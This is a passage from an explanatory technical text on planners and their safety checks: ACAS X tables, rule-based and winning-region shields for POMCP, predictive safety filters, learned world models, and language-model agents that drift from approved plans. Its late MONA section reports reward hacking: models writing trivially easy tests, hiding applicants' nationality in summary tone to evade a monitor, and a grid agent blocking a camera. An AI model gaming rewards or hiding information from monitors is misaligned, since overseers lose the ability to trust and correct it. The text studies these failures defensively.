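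The safety conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so a state that fails them may still be safe. The comparison also tests only the sampled points, while ACAS X interpolates between them, and beyond 1,000 feet the sampled distances are 500 feet or more apart. It assumes that the states of both aircraft are known exactly, so it doesn't test how ACAS X weights costs by its belief about those states. It also assumes that the other aircraft never turns or changes its vertical speed. Jeannin and colleagues therefore call the comparison a thorough test of the table, not a verification.

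### Few variables, a fixed task and a stable environment

Both methods depend on having few state variables. For an encounter with two other aircraft, a full table like the one Jeannin and colleagues tested would need five more variables. With the same sampled values, the number of combinations would rise from 648 billion to about 5 × 10²⁰. ACAS X instead has a special advisory to level off when there are several threats. PocMan has about 10⁵⁶ states, far too many for any such table.

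The task must also stay the same, or change only in ways the designer anticipated. Bemporad shows that an explicit controller can treat its target and limits as additional variables, so one law covers many settings, but each added variable enlarges the space that the regions have to fill. ACAS X has the same aim on every flight, but different types of aircraft need different versions. MGHPCC's *ACAS X* lists separate ones for airliners, large and small drones, and helicopters.

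Finally, the environment must be stable enough for the rule to remain valid until engineers can replace it. According to *The explicit solution of model predictive control via multiparametric quadratic programming*, an explicit controller inherits the stability and performance properties of the MPC problem it solves. It is also equally exposed to model errors. If a disturbance pushes the scalar system to 1.1, the three-line law has no entry for that state. The ACAS X designers could recompute their table in 10 minutes when a model changed, but each new version then had to go through the radar recordings, simulations and stress tests again.

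## Extracting rules from a planner's decisions and blocking unsafe ones

Most problems that call for POMCP are far too large for a table like the one in ACAS X. *Rule-based Shielding for Partially Observable Monte-Carlo Planning* notes that POMCP scales to such problems because it avoids a complete representation of its policy, but that not having one also makes the policy hard to interpret and very complex to verify. POMCP computes actions only for the beliefs it encounters, so the information an engineer would need to explain why it chose one action instead of another may not exist.

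Engineers can infer a readable rule from the planner's recorded decisions. They can also add a *shield*, a separate check that removes unsafe actions from the planner's choices before the agent executes one. A shield can use an inferred rule or a safety analysis that engineers carry out in advance.

### Fitting a rule to recorded decisions

Mazzi, Castellini and Farinelli (2021), in *Identification of Unexpected Decisions in Partially Observable Monte-Carlo Planning*, infer rules in four steps:

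1. Run the planner many times and record the belief and the chosen action at every step.
2. Have an expert write a *rule template*, a logical formula that links actions to beliefs but leaves the thresholds blank.
3. Use a solver to find the thresholds that match as many recorded decisions as possible.
4. List the decisions that break the fitted rule, and measure how far each one is from complying.

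For the Tiger problem, the template is to open a door if the probability that the treasure is behind it is at least y, and to listen if that probability is at most x for both doors. The expert also requires y to be above 0.9.

The solver in step 3 handles a *MAX-SMT* problem. SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) is the task of finding values that make a set of logical and arithmetic statements true. In MAX-SMT, some statements are hard and must hold, while the rest are soft, and the solver satisfies as many of those as it can. Here the expert's minimum of 0.9 is a hard statement, and the recorded decisions supply the soft ones. For example, if the agent opened a door at a probability of 0.97, y should be at most 0.97.

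Suppose the record contains three openings at 0.97, four listens at 0.85 or below, and one opening at 0.5. Setting x to 0.85 and y to 0.97 fits every decision except the opening at 0.5, which no permitted value of y fits. Other thresholds, such as a y of 0.92, would fit equally well. The solver breaks the tie by choosing the values closest to the recorded beliefs.

### Finding faulty decisions

To test the method, Mazzi and colleagues gave POMCP a wrong exploration constant. The correct value for the Tiger problem is 110, the difference between the best and worst rewards. With a lower value, the search sometimes stops testing an action too early and chooses a worse one. This fault is hard to notice because it affects decisions at random.

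In one record made with a constant of 40, the fitted rule was to listen when the belief was at most 0.847 and open a door when it was at least 0.966. The rule doesn't cover beliefs between these values, such as 0.9, because the record contained none. One more growl from the leading side takes the belief from about 0.85 to 0.97.

Of the 2,659 decisions in this record, 1,058 broke the rule, but many did so only slightly, such as listening at 0.8471. To separate these from real faults, the method generates random beliefs that satisfy the rule and finds the one nearest to the belief in question. It uses the *Hellinger distance*, which runs from 0 for identical beliefs to 1 for beliefs with no states in common:

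$$
H(P,Q)=\frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\sqrt{\sum_i\big(\sqrt{p_i}-\sqrt{q_i}\big)^2}
$$

Opening a door at 0.86 is about 0.14 away from complying with the rule, and opening one at 0.5 is about 0.42 away. With a cut-off of 0.045, the method flagged 637 decisions, which were exactly those that differed from the problem's known optimal policy.

Mazzi and colleagues also compared their method with isolation forest, a standard program for finding unusual data points. They used 50 records of 1,000 runs for each setting. The F1 score in the table, which is 1 at best, combines the share of flagged decisions that were wrong with the share of wrong decisions that the method flagged.

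| Exploration constant | Wrong decisions | F1, fitted rule | F1, isolation forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85 | 0.04% | 0.979 | 0.020 |
| 65 | 2.0% | 0.999 | 0.771 |
| 40 | 24% | 0.980 | 0.437 |

Isolation forest assumes that faults are rare, so it does badly when a quarter of the decisions are wrong. When almost none are wrong, false alarms far outnumber the real faults. The rule method took about 14 seconds per record, compared with less than one second for isolation forest.

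The comparison favours the rule method because it uses an expert's description of good behaviour, which isolation forest does not have. The researchers picked the cut-off that scored best on the test records for both methods, so the scores show the best case for each method.

### Using the rule as a shield

*Rule-based Shielding* turns the fitted rule into a check that runs before each search. An action is allowed if the rule doesn't mention it, if the belief satisfies the rule for that action, or if the belief is within a distance of 0.10 of one that does. POMCP then searches as usual, except that its first action must be allowed. If no action is allowed, the agent takes a default safe action, such as listening.

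The second test problem was *velocity regulation*, in which a robot travels along a path of eight segments. Each segment is clear, lightly obstructed or heavily obstructed, but the robot has only a noisy sensor to tell which. Higher speeds earn more reward, and a collision carries a penalty of 100. At top speed, the chance of a collision is 2.8% in a clear segment, 11% in a lightly obstructed segment and 25% in a heavily obstructed segment. The template covers only the choice of top speed.

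The table shows average discounted rewards over 1,000 runs for Tiger and 100 for velocity regulation. The researchers fitted each shield to records from the faulty planner it then had to correct.

| Problem | Exploration constant | Without shield | With shield | Decisions changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger | 110 (correct) | 3.70 | 3.70 | 0 |
| Tiger | 60 | 3.09 | 3.70 | 121 |
| Tiger | 40 | −4.17 | 3.70 | 647 |
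| Velocity | 103 (correct) | 24.7 | 26.0 | 7 |
| Velocity | 90 | 18.0 | 22.7 | 12 |
| Velocity | 70 | 4.9 | 9.0 | 51 |
| Velocity | 50 | 0.7 | 1.6 | 171 |

In the Tiger problem, the shield restores the optimal result even for a badly faulty planner. But at every belief the agent can reach, only one action passes the check. The fitted rule is therefore a complete written policy, and the planner's search no longer affects the decision.

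Velocity regulation is a better test because the planner still has choices to make. With the correct constant, the shield changed only 7 of 3,500 decisions and raised the average reward by 5%. POMCP had occasionally run too few simulations to detect the risk of moving fast. With a constant of 50, the improvement was not statistically significant, because the planner also made many mistakes at lower speeds, which the rule doesn't cover.

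### What the record and the template leave out

A fitted rule summarises the recorded decisions and may not hold elsewhere. If a dangerous belief comes up once in 10,000 steps, a record of 3,500 steps has a 70% chance of missing it. In that case, the fitted thresholds can't be used to predict what the planner would do when it holds that belief.

*Active Generation of Logical Rules for POMCP Shielding* (Mazzi, Castellini and Farinelli, 2022) reduces this problem by choosing which beliefs to test. The program fits two versions of the rule. The strict version stays as close as possible to the beliefs at which the planner chose the action, and the loose version extends as far as it can without covering beliefs at which the planner chose something else. The program then queries the planner at reachable beliefs between the two and stops when the thresholds differ by less than 0.02. In velocity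 regulation, this produced the best shield after 10 runs, compared with 35 for the original method, but the rule's F1 score as a description of the planner reached only 0.79. Querying refines only the thresholds in the template, so it cannot find a relevant factor that the expert left out.

The result depends heavily on the expert's template. *Risk-aware shielding of Partially Observable Monte Carlo Planning policies* (Mazzi, Castellini and Farinelli, 2023) describes an expert who mistakenly writes that the robot should move fast only when a segment is very hard to cross. The method would then flag many sensible decisions, such as moving fast when the robot is 99% confident that the way is clear. An engineer reading the list of flagged decisions would notice the mistake, but a shield built from the same template would block the sensible action.

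The 2023 paper also applies the method to RockSample, with a template that requires at least 80% confidence before the rover samples a rock. With 32,768 or fewer simulations per decision, the fitted threshold was always 0.80, the lowest value the expert allowed. With 2,048 simulations, the planner sampled 237 times with confidence below that threshold. The threshold here mainly reflects the expert's requirement, so the number of violations is more informative about the planner.

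The main addition in that paper is a *risk-aware* rule, which includes a limit on the probability of a bad outcome. For velocity regulation, the limit on collision risk is 5%. The fitted rule allows top speed if the segment is clear with probability at least 0.910, or if it is heavily obstructed with probability at most 0.011. The solver checks the risk at the belief where both probabilities equal their thresholds, and the risk there is below 4%. But a belief needs to meet only one condition. A robot that is certain the segment is lightly obstructed meets the second, and its collision risk at top speed is 11%. The rule therefore doesn't enforce the 5% limit at every belief it allows, although the noisy sensor makes such certainty unlikely.

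The shield also tolerates near misses, which weakens its limits further. In a problem with two states, a tolerated distance of 0.10 allows 80% confidence to satisfy a rule that requires 90%.

### Blocking every action that could lead to failure

A shield can offer a stronger guarantee if engineers analyse the model before the agent acts. Sheng, Parker and Feng (2023), in *Safe POMDP Online Planning via Shielding*, require the agent to reach its goal with probability one and to enter an unsafe state with probability zero. Whether this is possible depends only on the *belief support*, the set of states with nonzero probability. A solver computes a *winning region*, a collection of supports from which some policy meets both requirements. The shield allows an action only if every support that could result from it is in the winning region.

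In one example, a robot on a grid moves one cell at a time but overshoots by a cell 20% of the time. It may be in column 2 or column 3, and there is an obstacle in column 5. The shield blocks a move east, however unlikely the robot is to be in column 3, because from there it could overshoot into the obstacle.

This requirement is too strict for some problems. In the Tiger problem, any growl can be misleading, so there is always some probability that the tiger is in either position. No policy can find the treasure without some risk of meeting the tiger, so the winning region is empty. A rule with a threshold has an advantage in such problems because it can allow a small risk.

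Sheng and colleagues tested two ways to combine the shield with POMCP. One checks only the first action of each search, as *Rule-based Shielding* does. The other also removes unsafe actions inside the simulations. The table gives averages over 10 runs.

| Problem | States | Unsafe states entered without shield | Return without shield | Return, first action checked | Return, whole search checked |
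|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacles, 9 × 9 | 82 | 1.9 | 974 | 939 | 964 |
| Refuelling, 12 × 12 | 1,081 | 192.1 | −199 | −248 | 934 |
| Rocks, 6 × 6 | 4,157 | 0.7 | 1,001 | 841 | 1,062 |
| Rocks, 9 × 9 | 1.2 million | 1.9 | 1,008 | −119 | 540 |

With either shield, the robot never entered an unsafe state. Checking only the first action often lowered the return sharply, because the search still valued each action using simulated futures that included unsafe moves. The shield would later block those moves, so the values included rewards the robot could not collect. Checking the whole search removes this mismatch, but the return in the largest rocks problem still fell by almost half.

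The analysis requires a list of every possible transition and observation, whereas POMCP alone needs only a simulator. Computing the winning region usually took a few seconds, but it exceeded the one-hour limit on three of the nine test problems. Sheng and colleagues solved those three by dividing the model into parts, such as the rooms of a building, and analysing each part separately. Separate analysis can block a safe action if the only safe route after it leaves a room and comes back. Checking actions throughout the search increased the time per decision from 0.87 to 1.40 seconds in the largest rocks problem, but reduced it from 1.54 to 0.62 seconds in the refuelling problem.

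The winning region is defined over exact supports, but POMCP's particles only approximate them. Suppose only five particles place the robot in column 3. The first-action check simulates each particle once, so there is a 33% chance that none of the five overshoots and the shield allows the dangerous move. Sheng and colleagues acknowledge that sampled beliefs can miss unsafe states and say that the first-action check needs enough particles.

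### A minimum payoff on every run

*Optimizing Expectation with Guarantees in POMDPs* (Chatterjee, Novotný and colleagues, 2017) avoids this weakness by tracking the set of possible states exactly, separately from the particles. Its planner maximises the average payoff subject to a minimum that every run must meet.

In the paper's example, a robot earns 100 for mining some ore, and each step of delay halves the payoff. The ore is type 1 with probability 0.9 and type 2 otherwise. The robot can use a method for type 1 ore, which fails permanently if the ore is type 2. It can use a safe method, which works 60% of the time and otherwise does nothing. It can also use a step to identify the ore with a sensor.

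| Policy | Average payoff | Worst payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Use the type 1 method immediately | 45 | 0 |
| Try the safe method up to twice, then use the sensor | 37 | 6.25 |
| Try the safe method once, then use the sensor | 35 | 12.5 |
| Use the sensor immediately | 25 | 25 |

Before the run, the program computes F(B), the highest payoff that the agent can guarantee from any set of possible states B. It treats chance as an opponent that always picks the worst outcome. If the agent still needs a payoff of m, it may take an action with immediate reward r only if the following holds for every set B′ that could result:

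$$
r+\gamma F(B')\ge m
$$

After each step, the required payoff becomes (m − r)/γ. If it starts at 12, the safe method is allowed at first because the sensor still guarantees 12.5 after a failed attempt. If the attempt fails, the robot needs 24 from that point on. Another attempt would guarantee only 12.5, so the robot has to use the sensor, which guarantees 25. The allowed actions differ even though the robot's belief is the same before both decisions, so the implicit policy depends on the required payoff as well as the belief.

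For a version of RockSample with about 10,000 states, the advance computation took 184 seconds and each decision took 0.8 seconds. The average payoff stayed near 15.7 for guaranteed minimums up to 6 and fell to 11.3 for minimums above 6.5. The advance computation takes exponential time in the worst case, but the program can stop early and use a lower guarantee that is still valid. Computing exact guarantees also requires rewards that the agent can observe.

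The guarantee holds no matter how roughly the particles represent the belief, but it requires a model that includes every outcome that can really happen. A missing failure mode would invalidate the guarantee, as it would a winning region.

### Keeping a safe backup plan

These methods work with a finite list of states, so they do not directly suit equipment whose state varies continuously. For such systems, Wabersich and Zeilinger developed the *predictive safety filter*, which checks the input that another controller proposes. That controller can be a learned program or a person. The filter uses the constraints of model predictive control, including a terminal set, but replaces the usual objective. If the proposed input is u_p, it solves

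$$
\min_{u(0),\dots,u(N-1)}\ \big(u(0)-u_p\big)^2
$$

subject to the model, the limits and the condition that the last predicted state lies in the terminal set. The filter applies the first input and keeps the rest as a backup plan. If the proposed input leaves a safe backup, it passes unchanged. Otherwise, the filter substitutes the nearest input that does. If the solver finds nothing in time, the system follows the previous backup plan.

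In the scalar example from the section on model predictive control, suppose the other controller always proposes u = 0. The filter then minimises u², like that section's one-step controller, so it makes the same choices if it has the same horizon and terminal set. It accepts u = 0 at x = 0.3, where the state would reach only 0.6, and changes it to −0.8 at x = 0.9.

A smaller terminal set makes the filter more conservative. If the set runs from −0.5 to 0.5 and the horizon is three steps, the filter changes the input in state 0.9 to −0.925, although −0.8 would have been safe.

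The engineer needs a model, a terminal set and, for real equipment, a bound on disturbances and model errors. At every step, the system must also solve an optimisation problem much like the one in model predictive control.

The filter keeps the system within its limits but doesn't ensure that it does anything useful. In the scalar example, the filter keeps the state safe but, like the one-step controller, never brings it to the target.

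## Learned world models and language-model agents that replan

Most of the planners described so far use a model that engineers wrote. Some recent AI systems run the same loop with a model that a neural network learned from data. Robots that plan with a learned model follow model predictive control closely. Language-model agents also act, observe and decide again, but many do no search, and those that write plans often depart from their plans.

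### A robot arm that plans towards a picture

V-JEPA 2-AC is a learned model from Meta that predicts how a scene will change when a robot arm moves. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (*V-JEPA 2*, 2025) trained it in two stages. First, a network called an encoder learned from more than a million hours of internet video to turn images into *representations*, which are large arrays of numbers. It was trained to predict the representations of hidden parts of a video instead of their pixels, so it could ignore unpredictable details, such as the position of each leaf on a tree.

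In the second stage, another network learned how the representation changes after each movement of a robot arm. It was trained on less than 62 hours of video of a remotely controlled arm. The data included the gripper's position but no labels for the task or for whether the attempt succeeded.

To choose an action, the robot's program follows these steps:

1. Encode the current camera image and a goal image.
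2. Sample many action sequences and predict the representation that each one leads to.
3. Score each sequence by the distance between its predicted representation and that of the goal image.
4. Sample new sequences around the best ones, and repeat this several times.
5. Execute the first action, take a new image and start again.

The score in step 3 is

$$
\mathcal{E}(a_1,\dots,a_T)=\big\| P(a_1,\dots,a_T;\,s,z)-z_g \big\|_1
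$$

Here z and z_g are the representations of the current image and the goal image, s is the position of the gripper, and P is the learned model's prediction after T actions. The distance is the sum of the absolute differences between P and z_g, and a lower score is better.

In the timed tests, the horizon was a single action, which could move the gripper by at most about 13 centimetres. The planner scored 800 candidates in each of ten rounds, which took 16 seconds. A planner that looks one action ahead cannot plan to grasp a cup and then carry it somewhere. For pick-and-place tasks, the researchers therefore supplied the long-term plan as three goal images, showing the object in the gripper, near its destination and in place. The program worked towards the first image for 4 steps, the second for 10 and the third for 4.

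The researchers tested the system in two labs that do not appear in the training data, with ten attempts at each task in each lab. The table compares it with Octo, a model trained to copy human operators' actions.

| Task | Octo | V-JEPA 2-AC |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 15% | 65% |
| Grasp a box | 0% | 25% |
| Move while holding a cup | 15% | 75% |
| Move while holding a box | 70% | 75% |
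| Pick up and place a cup | 15% | 80% |
| Pick up and place a box | 10% | 65% |

Planning speed also mattered. With Cosmos, a video-generation model, the same method took four minutes per action even though it scored only a tenth as many candidates, and the robot never completed a pick-and-place task.

The learned model is only roughly right. In one example, the correct movement was 10 centimetres, but the model gave its best score to a movement of about 5. Replanning makes up for this kind of error, because four actions that each covered half the remaining distance would together cover 94% of the original distance. Replanning helps less when the model gets the direction wrong. The model has to infer from the image which way the arm's axes point, often without seeing the arm's base, and Assran and colleagues tried several camera positions by hand before they found one that worked well.

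This planner does not maintain a belief state. Like the certainty-equivalent planners in an earlier section, it makes one prediction for each action sequence and treats that prediction as certain. It would push a box aside to see what is behind it only if that also brought the scene closer to the goal image.

### An explicit objective and guardrails

Yann LeCun, who worked on V-JEPA 2, argues that systems of this type are easier to make safe than language models. These systems choose actions by minimising an explicit cost while they run, so designers can add *guardrails*, which are further costs or limits that every plan must respect. A language model generates output without minimising such a cost.

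Part of this argument holds for V-JEPA 2-AC. An operator can give the robot a new goal by changing a picture, without further training. Assran and colleagues also limited the size of each movement directly, because the training data contained few large movements.

However, the planner can only apply a guardrail to predicted outcomes, which may be wrong, and comparing more candidates gives it more chances to run into a mistake in the model. Suppose a guardrail forbids knocking over a glass, and the model fails to predict the accident for one harmful movement in 1,000. A search that scores 8,000 candidates could include several of these movements, and it will choose one if it has the best score.

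The cost function may also leave out something important. V-JEPA 2-AC's cost measures only the distance from the goal image. If a cracked glass and an intact one have almost the same representation, the planner assigns them almost the same cost. A guardrail against cracks would not help, because it would have to detect the crack from the same representation.

A guardrail also protects the system only up to the planning horizon. Plans that respect every limit within the horizon can still lead to a state from which the system cannot avoid violating one later, as with the one-step controller in the section on model predictive control. V-JEPA 2-AC has no terminal set to prevent this and no known bound on its model's errors.

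### Agents that write their next action

A language-model agent is a program that uses a language model to choose actions. The program sends the model a description of the task, the history so far and the latest observation. The model writes a command, such as an instruction to click a button on a web page. The program executes the command, adds the result to the history and prompts the model again.

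In ReAct, a 2022 design, the model writes some reasoning before each action but does not commit to later actions. Other agents first write a list of steps and then work through it. Some keep the list fixed, while others revise the remaining steps as observations arrive.

Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) tested all of these designs in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* The table shows the share of tasks each agent completed in ALFWorld, a simulated household, and in SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software faults.

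| Tasks | Model | One step at a time | Fixed plan | Revised plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household | DeepSeek-V4 | 44% | 56% | 63% |
| Household | Qwen3.6 | 54% | 55% | 66% |
| Household | Gemma 4 | 11% | 52% | 55% |
| Software | DeepSeek-V4 | 38% | 37% | 40% |
| Software | Qwen3.6 | 18% | 30% | 24% |
| Software | Gemma 4 | 13% | 25% | 17% |

Revising the plan helped every model on the household tasks, but two of the three models did better on the software faults with a fixed plan. Replanning therefore does not always help these agents, even though new observations give them more information.

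*Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?* (2024) presents WebDreamer, an agent that uses a language model to simulate and score the likely outcomes of possible web actions before it acts. None of the previous designs requires such predictions, so WebDreamer is closer to model predictive control, with a language model in place of the equations. Simulating actions first suits the web because an agent often cannot undo a purchase or a sent message. The paper also introduces Dreamer-7B, a model trained for these predictions on more than 3.1 million synthetic interactions.

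Oota and colleagues also tested an agent that tries several plans in the environment itself and keeps the best run. With DeepSeek-V4, it completed 92% of the household tasks. But it had several attempts at each task, and outside a simulation an agent often has only one.

### How often to plan

Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2025), in *Learning When to Plan*, studied how often an agent should write a new plan. In their account, replanning is worthwhile when

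$$
\mathbb{E}\big[V(c,p_{\text{new}})-V(c,p_{\text{old}})\big] > C_{\text{tokens}}+C_{\text{latency}}+C_{\text{noise}}
$$

Here c is everything in the agent's context, p_old is the existing plan, p_new is a new one, and V is the expected future reward. The terms on the right are the computation needed to write the new plan, the delay, and the harm from changing course too often. An old plan usually becomes less useful as the situation changes, so the left side tends to grow with time.

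The first test used Llama 3.3, a model with 70 billion parameters, in the survival game Crafter. The number of tokens, or word fragments, that the model writes is a rough measure of how much computation it uses.

| New plan | Score | Tokens written |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.343 | 560 |
| Every 4 steps | 0.379 | 11,511 |
| Every step | 0.349 | 38,836 |

Planning at every step used 69 times as many tokens as never planning, for almost the same score. In a second test, agents had to find their way through a network that was only partly visible to them. The agent that planned at every step went straight back to the place it had just left more often than the others did. The agent that kept ordering machine parts, described in an earlier section, had a similar problem. Paglieri and colleagues suggest that frequent planning makes the agent keep changing course, and that long histories draw the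 model's attention away from relevant information.

The best replanning frequency depends on the model and the task. In the network test, Gemini 2.5 Flash did best with no plan or about one plan at the start. It did badly in Crafter when it planned at every step, partly because it confused the marker for a plan with the markers for its own reasoning, a formatting error that reveals little about planning. These models date from 2024 and 2025, so the best frequencies may differ for newer ones.

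Models told to plan when necessary tended to plan either always or never, so Paglieri and colleagues trained a smaller model, with 8 billion parameters, to decide when to plan. It learned first from 1,024 example games that contained plans at various intervals, and then from the rewards it earned by playing. It scored 0.387 and wrote 1,714 tokens, whereas a model with the same training but no plans scored 0.298. Without the example games, an agent that learned to plan scored 0.210, lower than the 0.274 of an agent that never planned.

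The trained agent never calculates the two sides of the inequality, and its training only encourages it to act as if it did. It therefore cannot guarantee that keeping an old plan is safe. The method in an earlier section can, because it skips a search only when it has calculated bounds on the values of the actions.

### No belief, no stated objective and no error bound

With POMCP and DESPOT, an engineer can count the particles to see what probability the planner assigns to each state. A language-model agent has only a text record of its observations. It can state a probability when asked, but its next action may not be consistent with that number. It can also lose old evidence. Paglieri and colleagues' agents received at most the last 16 observations, while a correctly updated belief reflects every observation.

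The two planners also maximise a reward that their designers specified. A language-model agent instead works from an instruction, such as to repair a software fault. Rewards may have shaped the model during training, but a typical agent does not calculate the expected reward of each command before choosing one, so an engineer cannot look up how much better the chosen command was than the next best. WebDreamer produces scores, but they come from a language model and may not agree with any fixed objective.

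The error bounds in earlier sections rely on a known model, a belief and a reward. Without these, engineers have to judge an agent by testing it, and results vary from run to run. In *From Plan to Action*, Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) ran a coding agent three times on each of 497 software faults with the same instructions. Depending on the language model, 58% to 81% of the faults had the same outcome in all three runs.

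V-JEPA 2-AC falls between the two groups. It has a stated objective, but no belief and no bound on its errors.

### Plans that a person approves

Language-model agents can write a plan in ordinary language, which makes them easier for a person to check in advance. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a research system from Microsoft that browses the web, handles files and runs code. Before it starts a task, it shows the user a list of steps. The user can edit the list or ask for another, and the agent does not begin until the user accepts one.

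A plan might have two steps: find recent papers on a topic, then write a program that puts their details in a table. The user approves those steps, and the agent later chooses the clicks and writes the code, usually without further approval. As the agent works, a language model repeatedly checks whether the current step is complete and whether the plan still makes sense. If the model determines that a new plan is necessary, the user must approve it.

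This safeguard depends on the model detecting that it needs a new plan. If the agent drifts from an approved step and the model does not detect it, the user receives no new approval request. The user can still watch the actions, pause the agent and take over its browser.

Magentic-UI also has an *action guard*, which checks individual actions before the agent executes them. Developers label each type of action in advance:

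- If an action is always irreversible, such as uploading a file, the system asks the user.
- If it is never irreversible, such as scrolling, the system goes ahead.
- If it may be irreversible, such as clicking a button, a language model decides whether to ask the user.

The guard does the same job as the shields in the previous section, but it relies on these labels and a language model's judgement.

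Mozannar and colleagues removed the user from the system for their automated benchmarks. Those scores therefore do not measure how much plan approval helps.

### How closely agents follow a written plan

Approving a plan is of limited use if the agent does something else. Oota and colleagues gave agents their own plans as text and let them act one step at a time. A program then checked whether each agent had carried out all the checkable steps in the right order, allowing extra actions in between. The table shows the share of runs that passed, as a range across three language models.

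| Tasks | Plans of 4–5 steps | Plans of 6–7 steps | Plans of 8–10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household (ALFWorld) | 37–50% | 5–21% | 0–1% |
| Web pages (Mind2Web) | 25–39% | 13–31% | 9–13% |
| Software (SWE-bench Verified) | 13–26% | 4–16% | 6–21% |
| Websites (WebArena) | 59–69% | 40–64% | 18–52% |

Longer plans would fail this test more often even if agents were equally reliable at every step. An agent with an 80% chance of carrying out each step would carry out all of a five-step plan 33% of the time and all of a nine-step plan 13% of the time. The decline in the household tasks is much steeper.

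The exact percentages are uncertain because it is hard to say when an agent has followed a plan. Two people who judged 100 of the household runs agreed only weakly, with a score of 0.35 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The program agreed with them about as well, with scores of 0.31 and 0.34.

A surrounding program can enforce the order of the steps by giving the agent one at a time, but the agent may still not finish. With a fixed plan and a limited number of actions, agents completed every step in only 54% to 73% of the household tasks. A language model also rated the plans for these tasks, but its ratings were poor predictors of the agents' success, with a correlation never above 0.18.

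Liu and colleagues studied plans that come from the developer instead of the agent. They told a coding agent to find the relevant code, reproduce the fault with a test, repair the fault and validate the repair. They measured compliance as the cube root of the product of three fractions, which measure how many of the phases occurred, how many occurred in the right order, and how far the agent kept to the phases in the plan. An agent that only finds and repairs the code has fractions of 0.5, 0.5 and 1, so it scores 0.63.

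Across 21,120 runs with different plans and four language models, compliance with the plan varied widely. Three of the models often skipped the reproduction phase. Repeating the plan every five steps increased the number of repairs for all four models, which suggests that the agents partly lose track of a plan as the history grows. The models also performed many of the same phases without any plan, presumably because they had learned them in training, so a plan may not be the reason an agent's behaviour matches it.

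A plan can also make an agent less successful. Removing a phase from the instructions often did more harm than giving no plan, although one model's results suffered partly because it began writing badly formatted commands. Each model also repaired 4 to 16 faults that it consistently failed to repair with the standard plan. In the cases that Liu and colleagues examined, the plan led the agent to write a faulty test, and the agent then kept changing its repair without ever passing that test. Without a plan, the agent skipped the test and wrote a correct repair, though it may have seen the solution in its training data.

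## What a reviewer can judge when there is no plan to read

Before a company puts a replanning system to work, someone usually has to decide whether it is safe enough. That reviewer may be a regulator, a customer or the company's own safety team. Since there is no contingent plan to read, it seems natural to conclude that the reviewer has to examine the planning procedure. The reasoning runs as follows:

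1. A review before the run can cover only what the designers have fixed before the run.
2. A system that replans fixes only its procedure and, after each search, its next action.
3. One action, seen alone, reveals little about where it leads.
4. A review before the run therefore has to judge the procedure.

The conclusion holds for a planner such as POMCP that runs unattended, but each premise has exceptions that designers can use. If the planning task is small enough, engineers can also avoid the problem by computing the whole policy in advance, as they did for most of ACAS X.

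### Reviewing during the run

A reviewer can approve each action just before the system executes it, or approve the work one stage at a time, instead of reviewing everything at the start.

The main drawback of reviewing each decision is the attention it requires. The self-driving golf cart in an earlier section chose its speed three times a second, or 10,800 times an hour. A person who spent ten seconds on each decision would need 30 hours to review one hour of driving. At the same rate, reviewing a language-model agent that completes a task in 40 actions would take less than seven minutes. Approving stages takes even less time, but the reviewer then sees a description of each stage and few of the actions in it.

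In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) move the step-by-step judgement into training. MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", is a form of reinforcement learning, which trains a program by making the actions that earn reward more likely. It is meant to prevent *reward hacking*, in which a program earns a high reward in a way its designers would not want.

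In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action gets credit for every reward that follows it. MONA replaces the later rewards with an overseer's judgement of the action itself:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{Ordinary training:}\quad & \max_{a_i}\ r(s_i,a_i)+\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{j>i}\gamma^{\,j-i}\,r(s_j,a_j)\Big]\\
\text{MONA:}\quad & \max_{a_i}\ r^I(s_i,a_i)+r^A(s_i,a_i)
\end{aligned}
$$

Here r^I is the immediate reward, and r^A is the overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later. The overseer makes this estimate without seeing what the action led to. The program therefore gains nothing from preparing a later reward hack unless the overseer approves of the preparation.

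Farquhar and colleagues compared the two methods in three small tests. In one, a language model wrote ten test cases for a programming problem and then wrote the program. It earned reward for correct test cases, however easy they were, and then for code that passed them. With ordinary training, the model wrote very easy test cases and earned high measured reward, but its code did badly on a separate set of good tests. The model trained with MONA earned less measured reward but wrote better code.

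In another test, a model had to rewrite a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decide on the loan from the rewritten text alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while the applicant's cash flow matched the right decision only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model with ordinary training hid the nationality in the tone of its summary. It described the gap between income and expenses favourably for a Welsh applicant, but as a concern for an otherwise identical English applicant. The MONA model scored about as well as is possible without using nationality, and changing the nationality made no difference to its decisions.

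In the remaining test, an agent on a grid earns 1 point for each box it pushes into a hole. A camera watches the hole and ends the game after one box. An agent with a long enough horizon learned to block the camera with a box and then score twice. The MONA agent, with a horizon of one step, pushed in one box as intended. In earlier sections, a longer horizon generally brought a planner closer to the best plan for its objective. In this test the objective is wrong, so getting closer to the best plan for that objective makes the behaviour worse.

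The overseer's judgement has to be independent of outcomes. In the loan test, the researchers also tried scoring each summary by the loan decision a fixed model made from it, much as a planner uses a rollout. The model writing the summaries then learned to convey the applicant's nationality to the fixed model through the summary's tone, and the reward hack returned.

The loan test is weaker evidence about the overseer. In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalising them, and the results barely changed. The improvement therefore came from removing the credit for later rewards, and the quality of the overseer hardly mattered.

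MONA can't prevent a hack that takes a single step, such as writing code that only returns the expected answers to the test cases. The program can also still gain by misleading the overseer about its present action. Farquhar and colleagues advise making each step as large as the overseer can judge accurately. They expect some loss of performance, because the program won't learn good strategies that the overseer doesn't recognise, and they do not recommend MONA for current systems.

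Once training ends, a MONA program can act without anyone approving its steps. A reviewer deciding whether to deploy it can still judge the procedure, which now includes how the overseer gave approval during training.

### Forecasts and commitments

A planner usually computes more than its next action, so it could show the reviewer its search tree or the path it expects to follow. Either would be a forecast that the next search may replace. For example, each forecast by the agent that kept ordering machine parts contained a single order, so a reviewer who approved every forecast would have approved an order at every step.

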